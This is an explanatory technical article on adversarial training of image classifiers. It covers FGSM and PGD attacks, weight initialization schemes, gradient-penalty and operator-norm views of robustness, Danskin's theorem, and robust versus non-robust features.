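# Why adversarial training improves robustness, and what the initial constraints on a network's parameters have to do with it

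## What is adversarial training, and what is fixed before it starts?

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models, mostly neural networks that classify images, to give the same answer when an input is deliberately changed by a small amount. At every step, a program looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the changed images. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) describes this as still the de facto approach to training robust models.

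A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, mostly weights. It passes an input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network with parameters $\theta$ predicts the correct label $y$ for the input $x$. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In practice, each step computes the gradient on a small random batch of the training data. Standard training uses unperturbed inputs.

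### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that standard training leaves networks vulnerable to barely visible changes in an image. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found such a change that made the network give a wrong label. They called the changed images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) made the digits hardly readable to people, yet about half still got the right label. With adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large, none did. Many of the same examples also fooled networks trained from different initial weights, so the weakness is not specific to one set of initial weights.

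Whether a change counts as small depends on a perturbation budget, ε, and on the norm that measures the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The same budget allows much larger changes under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets an attacker shift all 784 pixels by 0.3 each, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 8.4. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the ℓ∞ budget by the precision of sensors. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Researchers routinely set larger budgets, but there is a limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel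 by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within the budget. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the standard way had a clean accuracy of 99.2% but a robust accuracy of only 6.4% under a simple attack. After adversarial training, clean accuracy was 98.8% and robust accuracy was 89.3% against the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, adversarial training gave only 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used. The same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. A stronger attack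 might lower the figure further, so robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound on the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

### The objective and the attacks

Mądry and colleagues put the aim of adversarial training into one formula. For a training set of $n$ labelled inputs it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

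For each input $x_i$, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta_i$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The loss at that worst point is the adversarial loss. The sum averages it over the training set, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that make the average small. The formula is attractive because a low enough adversarial loss on an input guarantees that no perturbation within the budget fools the network there. It is less obvious how minimising the adversarial loss changes the weights.

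For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly at a reasonable cost, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and keeps the weights fixed. It then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, this single step would maximize it exactly under an ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that adversarial examples exist because networks are close to linear, but this explanation has not held up well. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces, with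 more breaks between them than along a random direction. A single step can therefore be a poor approximation of the worst case.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π brings the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. With an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from a random point within the budget, and used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. To test its reliability, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conceded that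 an isolated and much worse perturbation could still exist, but argued that methods using gradients seem unlikely to find one.

### One training step

In each step of adversarial training, the program draws a batch of training inputs, holds the weights fixed, and runs the attack on each input. It computes the loss on the attacked inputs, with their original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. It then moves the weights a small step against this gradient, as standard training would if the attacked inputs were the data. The attack on the next batch uses the new weights, so perturbations from earlier steps are of no further use.

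Updating the weights against the current worst perturbation might not lower the adversarial loss, because the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the method for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a direction of descent for the whole problem. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, since ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. They rely instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. Adversarial training also takes more computing time than standard training, since each update with a seven-step attack needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

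Adversarial training developed over about four years. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples from a pool they constantly refreshed into the training data, but their search for each example was slow, and the method became practical only with FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean and attacked inputs, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues then found that networks trained against FGSM with a large perturbation budget had no resistance to PGD, and trained on PGD examples instead.

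### The random start

Before training starts, the practitioner chooses the network's architecture, the perturbation budget and the attack, and initializes the weights. An initial parameter constraint is any restriction on the network's parameters that is in place at that point, such as the distribution from which random weights are drawn, the use of pretrained weights, or a limit on the norm of the weights.

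Most networks begin with random weights, usually drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero. The choice of variance depends on the architecture, in particular on the width (the number of units in a layer, here $m$) and the depth (the number of layers of weights). He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out the right variance for ReLU networks. A unit adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. If the weights are independent with variance $v$, the variance of the sum is $nv$ times the mean square of the inputs. The inputs come from the previous layer's ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero. Since those sums are distributed symmetrically around zero, the mean square of the inputs is half the variance of the sums. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by $nv/2$. Unless this factor is close to 1, the signal grows or shrinks exponentially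 with depth. Setting $v = 2/n$ makes it exactly 1.

The older rule, $v = 1/n$, fits layers without a ReLU. It is usually named after Yann LeCun, because of *Efficient Backprop* by Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998). In a ReLU network, it halves the variance at every layer. He and colleagues found that training a 30-layer network stalled completely under this rule but proceeded under their own. A 22-layer network trained under both. On a 14-layer network, the final error rates were nearly identical, 33.90% and 33.82%, so the choice seems to matter for clean accuracy mainly when it determines whether the network trains at all.

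The third common scheme is named after the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function that describes how a gradient step on one input changes the network's output on another. The name covers two different schemes. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gives every weight a variance of 1 and divides each layer's sums by $\sqrt{n}$. Before training, this produces the same distribution of functions as the LeCun rule (biases aside), but the output's derivative with respect to each weight is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so training proceeds differently. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same name for a scheme from *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018). The table gives the variances for a network with $d$ inputs, hidden layers of width $m$ and $o$ outputs.

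| Scheme | First layer | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $1/d$ | $1/m$ | $1/m$ |
| He | $2/d$ | $2/m$ | $2/m$ |
| NTK as in Zhu and colleagues | $2/m$ | $2/m$ | $1/o$ |
| NTK as in Jacot and colleagues | 1, sums divided by $\sqrt{d}$ | 1, sums divided by $\sqrt{m}$ | 1, sums divided by $\sqrt{m}$ |

Many current networks also have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, giving the signal a path around the block. The variance calculation above does not cover these connections.

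### Lazy training

The scale of the initial weights can also change the kind of training that follows. Write $h(w)$ for the function that a network with weights $w$ computes and $w_0$ for its initial weights. Close to the start, the network behaves like its linear approximation,

$$\bar h(w) = h(w_0) + Dh(w_0)(w-w_0),$$

where $Dh(w_0)$ is the derivative with respect to the weights. This is true of any smooth model for the first few steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when it stays true to the end, that is, when gradient descent on the network and on its linear approximation follow nearly the same path until training stops.

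They trace the effect to scale. If the network's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number α, the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/α to fit the data, and the derivative hardly changes over so short a distance. Larger initial weights have the same effect, as long as the initial output stays bounded, because doubling every weight in a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no biases multiplies the output by $2^q$. Great width can also have this effect. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under their scaling, the kernel stays constant during training as the width goes to infinity.

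Theorists like the lazy regime because linear models are well understood, and many proofs about robustness assume it. But the regime may not describe the networks people use. When Chizat and colleagues pushed standard image-recognition networks into it, the networks performed worse.

### Pretrained starts and norm limits

A pretrained start replaces the random draw with weights from earlier training, on other data or on an easier version of the problem. He and colleagues mention an early case in which another team first trained an eight-layer network, then used its weights to initialise deeper networks that would not train from scratch. A pretrained start constrains the parameters far more tightly than setting the variance of a random draw, because it specifies their values, and those values already encode something about images.

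A norm limit sets a maximum for some measure of the weights' size, such as the most that a layer's matrix can stretch any vector. After each update, the program scales the weights back if they exceed it. Like a random or pretrained start, the limit is chosen in advance, but it applies throughout training, while the start determines only where the weights begin. Weight decay, the common practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, discourages large weights without forbidding them. It gives some idea of how smaller weights affect robustness. When Szegedy and colleagues raised the penalty on a linear MNIST classifier from 0.0001 to 1, the average distortion needed to fool it on every training image rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but its error on clean test images rose from 7.4% to 20%.

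### Two things that are easily mistaken for constraints on the parameters

The perturbation budget ε limits how much an attacker may change an input. It places no direct limit on the weights, which can grow as large as training makes them under any ε. The random start inside PGD, also called random initialisation, is a point in the space of images. The program draws a new one each time it attacks an image, whereas it draws the initial weights once. Feng and Paudice write the starting point of the attack on input $i$ as $x_{i,0}$, which lies within the budget, and the initial weights as $w_0$, which they set to zero for their proofs on linear models.

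Some experiments vary several sources of randomness at once. Goodfellow and colleagues repeated their adversarial training on MNIST with five random seeds and got a clean test error of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once. Each seed determined the initial weights, the order of the batches and which units were randomly switched off during training, so this small difference cannot be attributed to the initial weights alone.

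## What does training on the worst-case loss do to the weights?

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has a short, exact solution that shows how each weight responds to the attack.

### A linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds the products, and predicts the label $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of the sum $w\cdot x$. Its margin on an input with label $y$ is $y\,w\cdot x$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, falls as the margin rises, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most.

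A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\sum_j w_j\delta_j$. An ℓ∞ budget lets every $\delta_j$ range separately from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, so an attacker can minimise the sum term by term. The lowest value of each term is $-\varepsilon|w_j|$, at $\delta_j=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$. Together the terms lower the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where the ℓ1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The adversarial loss is therefore

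$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)}\big)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big).$$

Feng and Paudice begin their analysis from this formula. FGSM finds the worst perturbation here in a single step, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a multiple of $w$. Whichever norm limits the perturbation, an attack with budget ε lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of $w$, which is the largest value that $w\cdot\delta$ can take when $\delta$ has norm 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

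Take an input $x=(1,\,0.1)$ with label $y=1$ and a budget of $\varepsilon=0.2$. The second feature is weaker than the budget, so an attacker can reverse its sign. Compare two settings of the weights:

| Weights | Clean margin | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ | Robust margin | Standard loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

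The robust margin is the margin left after the worst perturbation. The large second weight lowers the standard loss but raises the adversarial loss.

Gradient descent with step size η moves the weights by

$$\frac{\eta}{1+e^{m}}\,\big(y\,x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big),$$

where $m$ is the robust margin. With these numbers the bracket is $(0.8,\,-0.1)$, so the first weight grows and the second shrinks. In standard training it would be $(1,\,0.1)$, and both would grow. Once the second weight reaches zero it stays close to it, since a positive value pushes it down and a negative value pushes it up. An ℓ2 budget does not single out weak features in this way. It subtracts an amount proportional to each weight, so a weak feature keeps a small weight.

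With many training inputs, the change in feature $j$'s weight depends on a weighted average of $y_i x_{ij}$ over the data, which measures how well the feature agrees with the label. Inputs with small robust margins count most in this average. A positive weight shrinks whenever the average is below ε.

Unlike an ordinary penalty on large weights, the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ sits inside the loss. Doubling every weight doubles the robust margin, so if that margin is positive on every training input, scaling up the weights always lowers the adversarial loss, and the weights can grow without limit. Adversarial training changes the direction of the weight vector. Feng and Paudice prove that, in the limit, this direction is the one with the largest robust margin.

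The weights may take a very long time to get there. Starting from (1, 5), a thousand steps of size 1 on this single input bring them to about (8.6, 4.1) in adversarial training and (6.4, 5.5) in standard training. The smallest change per feature that flips the prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.71 with adversarial training and to 0.58 with standard training. It would be 1 if the second weight were zero. Because the updates are scaled by $1/(1+e^m)$, they shrink as the margin grows, and most of the initial weight on the weak feature remains. Even in the simplest model, a large initial weight on a weak feature can persist through any realistic amount of training. Still, Papailiopoulos (2019) and his co-authors proved that on linearly separable data, gradient methods reach a large margin in polynomially many steps if they train on adversarial examples, and may need exponentially many if they do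 not.

### A penalty on the input gradient

In a network, the same argument applies to a linear approximation of the loss around each input. For a small perturbation, $L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla_xL\cdot\delta$. The largest value of the last term within the budget is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, so for an ℓ∞ attack

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_1 .$$

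*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, to first order, minimising the adversarial loss means minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the input gradient. If half the training loss comes from clean inputs, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' version, the penalty has weight ε/2. With an ℓ2 budget, the penalty matches the one in double backpropagation, a method proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

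The formula also explains why random noise does much less damage. An attacker matches the sign of each pixel's change to the sign of the gradient at that pixel, so the effects add up, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel. On an MNIST image with 784 pixels and a gradient of equal size in each, the worst perturbation raises the loss by 784 units, while a random choice of signs typically changes it by about 28, the square root of 784.

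To test the approximation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They trained some with an explicit penalty on the gradient and others on one-step or PGD adversarial examples, varying the strength of each method. At each strength, the gradient penalty and the matching one-step attack gave almost the same accuracy and vulnerability. Across nearly all the methods, vulnerability depended on the average size of the gradient and hardly at all on which method produced it. PGD training offered no better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than a gradient penalty.

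These tests used a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Mądry and colleagues used a budget about six times as large, 8 on the 0–255 scale, and a linear approximation gets less accurate with distance. It can be inaccurate even for the linear classifier above, because the logistic loss curves. At the weights (1, 0), the approximation gives an adversarial loss of 0.367, and the true value is 0.371. At (1, 5), it gives 0.42, and the true value is 0.55. In a network, the gradient also changes within the budget whenever the perturbation switches a ReLU unit on or off. A loss can be flat at the training input and steep a short distance away, and a penalty on the gradient at the input would miss the steep part.

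### A limit on how far the output can move

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, looked at the network's whole output instead of its loss. The output consists of one score per class, called a logit. Near an input $x$, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by $J(x)\,\delta$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each pixel. Its operator norm,

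$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|J(x)\,v\|_q ,$$

is the furthest that a perturbation of size 1 in the ℓp norm can move the logits in the ℓq norm. When both norms are ℓ2, it equals the largest singular value of the matrix, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. With a single output and an ℓ∞ attack, it reduces to the $\|w\|_1$ of the linear classifier.

Roth and colleagues proved that training against PGD is equivalent to adding this operator norm to the loss as a penalty, under three conditions. All perturbations within the budget must lie in the same linear piece of the network. The attack's step size must go to infinity, with the perturbation projected back to the edge of the budget after each step. And the attack must maximise the distance between the clean and the attacked logits, whereas in practice it usually maximises the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the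 probability the network assigns to the correct class.

The proof relies on the similarity between PGD and the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. The power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by $J$ and then by its transpose, rescaling the result each time. Each PGD step does the same by running the network forwards and then computing the gradient backwards. Suppose that $J$ stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1. Ignoring the rescaling, each round multiplies the two components by 9 and 1. A vector that starts at (0.1, 1) becomes (0.9, 1) after one round, still closer to the direction that $J$ stretches less, and (8.1, 1) after two. This is why Roth and colleagues expect training with one-step attacks or gradient penalties to give too little protection against attacks with many steps.

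That conclusion conflicts with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that gradient penalties are as good as PGD training. The difference in perturbation budget probably explains much of the disagreement. Roth and colleagues chose the smallest budget at which almost every attack on a standard network succeeds, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured robustness to changes too small to see.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support most of the theory. Roth and colleagues compared adversarial training with a direct penalty on the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training input, tuned to give the same clean accuracy. Both methods strongly reduced the singular values at test images and made the network equally robust. A third method, which penalised the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, barely changed the Jacobian's singular values and added little robustness. The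 product of the layers' largest singular values is an upper limit on the stretching anywhere in input space, but it can be far above the actual stretching near the data. A network that separates its classes sharply needs a steep slope somewhere between them. Adversarial training reduces the slope around the training inputs but still allows a steep one elsewhere.

Adversarial training also makes the linear approximation more accurate. The adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear around test images for perturbations up to the size of the training budget. Their linear pieces were larger than a standard network's around test images, but not around random points in input space. The equivalence with a penalty is therefore more accurate for a network that is already robust than for one early in training, when the loss may still bend sharply within the budget.

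### Why a step at the attacked input should help

The approximations above describe what adversarial training minimises, but they don't show whether each update lowers the adversarial loss. Each update holds the worst perturbation fixed, although that perturbation changes with the weights.

Danskin's theorem gives the condition under which this is correct. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss on one input and $\phi(\theta)=\max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ for its adversarial loss. If $g$ is smooth in the weights, the slope of $\phi$ in a direction $h$ is

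$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\delta^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. When there is only one, the gradient of the adversarial loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation. The shift can be ignored because, at a maximum, a small move of the perturbation changes the loss only to second order.

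Several perturbations may tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues claimed in an appendix that the gradient at any one of them still gives a descent direction for the adversarial loss $\phi$. Their proof shows that $\phi$ rises along this gradient $h$, at a rate of at least $\|h\|^2$. If $\phi$ were smooth, it would therefore fall along $-h$. But a tie puts a kink in $\phi$, where the loss can rise along both $h$ and $-h$.

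*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the claim is false. Co-author Volkan Cevher gives the simplest counterexample in a talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The loss is $\theta\delta$, with a single weight $\theta$ and a perturbation $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the adversarial loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$, every perturbation gives the same loss. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1, and a gradient descent step of any size raises the adversarial loss.

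In that example θ is already at the minimum, so no step could have lowered the adversarial loss. But a tie can also make a step raise the loss when θ is not at the minimum. Suppose two perturbations tie at $\theta=(0,0)$, with losses $2\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $-\theta_1+\theta_2$. A step of size η against the gradient of the first leads to $(-2\eta,-\eta)$. The first loss falls by 5η, but the second rises by η, so the adversarial loss rises. A step to $(0,-\eta)$ would have lowered both losses.

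Latorre and colleagues propose a method, Danskin's Descent Direction, that finds this better step. It collects several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. In the example, one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second gives (0, 1), and a step against this combined gradient lowers both losses equally.

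How much this matters in practice depends on how often perturbations tie. Cevher reports, as Mądry and colleagues had, that attacks on one image from different starting points end far apart, with similar losses. Losses that are close but not equal cause this problem only when the steps are large. If the second loss in the example started 0.01 below the first, any step with η below 0.01 would still lower the adversarial loss.

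On CIFAR-10, the new method improved robustness faster early in training and made training more stable. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and variance. Latorre and colleagues concede that current theory cannot explain this. The objection is mathematically sound, but fixing the flaw has not produced a better method for the networks people use.

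Danskin's theorem also needs an exact maximum, which PGD cannot guarantee. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the maximization can stop training. In the one-weight example, an attack that returned $\delta=0$ would give a gradient of zero at every θ, even where the adversarial loss is large. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is still the worst point nearby, so a training step based on it reduces the loss at that adversarial example, even if a worse one exists elsewhere. Their argument has the same gap when perturbations tie, and it guarantees nothing about the worst case over the whole budget.

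Ties are much less of a problem when the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for the linear classifier. An appendix to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex form of the theorem, under which the gradient at any tied maximum is a valid subgradient, a substitute for the gradient at a kink. A step using this subgradient may raise the loss, but a small enough step still brings the weights closer to the best solution. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, because their loss isn't convex in the weights.

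### The experiments of 2017

Theory guaranteed so little about PGD training that the case for it rested on experiments. Mądry and colleagues trained two residual networks on CIFAR-10, one ten times as wide as the other, in three ways: on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, with a budget of 8. They then measured accuracy on all 10,000 test images.

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
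|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13 points in the narrow network and by only 8 in the wide one. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started from a tiny network and doubled its size repeatedly. The smallest networks learned to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. The researchers' explanation is that a simple boundary between classes may separate the training points and still cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, and a boundary that avoids all the boxes has to be more complicated.

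They also varied the budget at test time. The trained networks did at least as well against smaller perturbations as against those of the training size, but on MNIST, robust accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget exceeded 0.3. Under the penalty view, we would expect some protection beyond the training budget, since a smaller slope helps at every distance. The sharp drop suggests that the MNIST network learned a solution specific to the training budget.

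Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of the wide robust network independently, from different initial weights. The first copy correctly classified 50.0% of seven-step PGD examples computed on itself and 64.2% of those computed on the second copy. The most damaging perturbations are therefore partly specific to each training run.

### When the attack is too weak

The networks trained on FGSM examples show what happens when the inner maximisation fails. The wide one classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, which would have suggested an almost perfect defence, but it misclassified every PGD example. Mądry and colleagues attribute the result to FGSM's narrow range of perturbations, which the network learns to recognise. Researchers now call the collapse of robust accuracy in one-step training catastrophic overfitting.

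A loss that depends on a single pixel shows how FGSM training can fail. Suppose that the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter, peaks at a change of ε/2 and is low again at ε. FGSM follows the positive gradient straight to ε, where the training step has nothing to correct, so the peak at ε/2 remains. PGD takes smaller steps and would stop at the peak. FGSM training penalizes large gradients effectively only if the loss is close to linear within the budget, and it does nothing to keep the loss that way. At small budgets the loss is often linear enough that FGSM and PGD produce similar perturbations, as Mądry and colleagues noted, and one-step training then works.

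One-step training remains attractive because it takes relatively little computation. An early shortcut, called "free" adversarial training, updates the weights several times on the same batch and computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation together. It also carries the perturbation over to the next batch. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a large residual network trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 85.9% clean and 46.1% robust accuracy. According to *Fast is better than free* (2020), "free" training still took over 10 hours to train a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with minutes for standard training.

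That paper suggests that free training may have worked because its perturbations did not start from zero, and it adds a random start within the budget to FGSM. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) recounts that the resulting networks were about as robust as PGD-trained ones, even against strong attacks. In the one-pixel example, an attack that starts at −ε/2 and takes a step of ε lands exactly on the peak. The random start makes the attacked inputs more varied, so a network can no longer do well by lowering the loss at a few predictable points. But each attack still takes only one step, which may not find the worst perturbation even with a random start.

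### What remains unexplained

Cevher points out in his talk that an attack may miss a perturbation that fools the network even if it maximises the cross-entropy perfectly. Suppose there are three classes, of which the first is correct. One perturbation gives probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first has the higher loss, 1.08 against 0.80, but only the second produces a wrong prediction. Cevher and his colleagues therefore have the attack maximise the score of a wrong class minus that of the correct class, for each wrong class in turn. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora also replace the attack's loss, with one that lets them prove that PGD converges for two-layer networks. The account in terms of loss maximisation does not explain why ordinary adversarial training works even though it keeps the cross-entropy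 in the attack.

A smaller input gradient can come from different sets of weights. Mądry and colleagues inspected two robust MNIST networks that differed only in their random initial weights. In both, the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter passes on pixels above some threshold and sets the rest to zero, so changing a pixel by up to ε has no effect if the pixel is more than ε below the threshold. Both networks also gave the classes very unequal biases, in much the same pattern. The sparse filters resemble the linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget, where weak features lose their weight. But when Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand and trained it without adversarial examples, PGD caused it to misclassify every test image.

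The two networks reached similar solutions from different random draws, which suggests that the objective can matter more than the particular starting weights. But this evidence comes from only two networks, which drew their weights by the same rule and trained on almost black-and-white images, where thresholding is unusually effective. The gradient penalty is the same function of the weights wherever training begins, so knowing the penalty is not enough to predict which of many solutions with a low adversarial loss a network will reach, or how much of its initial weights will survive, as the second weight did in the linear example.

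## Why does adversarial training favour features that survive attack?

A penalty on the input gradient limits how much small input changes affect a network's output, but it does not determine which patterns in an image the network relies on. Feature-learning theory studies how a network comes to rely on particular patterns by following the weights of individual units through training. A feature is any input pattern that helps predict the label. It is robust if it still predicts the label after any perturbation within the budget, and non-robust otherwise.

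### Predictive but fragile patterns

Suppose that the label is +1 or −1 and that one strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches it on 90% of inputs. A hundred weak features each equal 0.3 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature predicts the label poorly on its own, but averaging them reduces the noise to 0.1, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. The most accurate classifier therefore relies on the weak features. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can shift each of them from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time, but cannot reverse the strong feature. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) bases its argument on an example of this kind.

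In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and his co-authors tested whether real images contain such patterns. They changed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the image with that class. About nine in ten labels now looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must have contained information about the classes that also holds for real images.

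This doesn't rule out other adversarial perturbations that exploit quirks of a single network. It also doesn't settle whether a network stores robust and non-robust features separately, so that training could keep one kind and drop the other.

### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that adversarial training removes a small contamination from features that standard training has already found, rather than favouring features that survive attack. In their account, it neither learns new robust features nor removes whole non-robust ones.

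They prove this for artificial data. Each input has the form

$$x = \mathbf{M}z+\xi ,$$

where the columns $\mathbf{M}_1,\dots,\mathbf{M}_d$ are perpendicular patterns of length 1, $z$ lists how much of each pattern is present, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are non-zero, and those have sizes between $1/\sqrt{k}$ and 1. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$, with all the $w^\star_j$ of similar size. This is a sparse coding model, which researchers often use for images, text and speech.

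A linear classifier has to add up all $d$ patterns, so an attacker can change its answer by shifting each one slightly against the label, with a total perturbation of ℓ2 norm about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If a classifier instead ignores every pattern below a threshold, small shifts affect only the $k$ or so patterns that are present, and it withstands perturbations up to about $1/\sqrt{k}$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=28$, the two limits are 0.01 and 0.19, ignoring constants. A two-layer network can represent the robust classifier, because ReLU units with a negative bias can apply such a threshold, but gradient descent on clean data does not find it.

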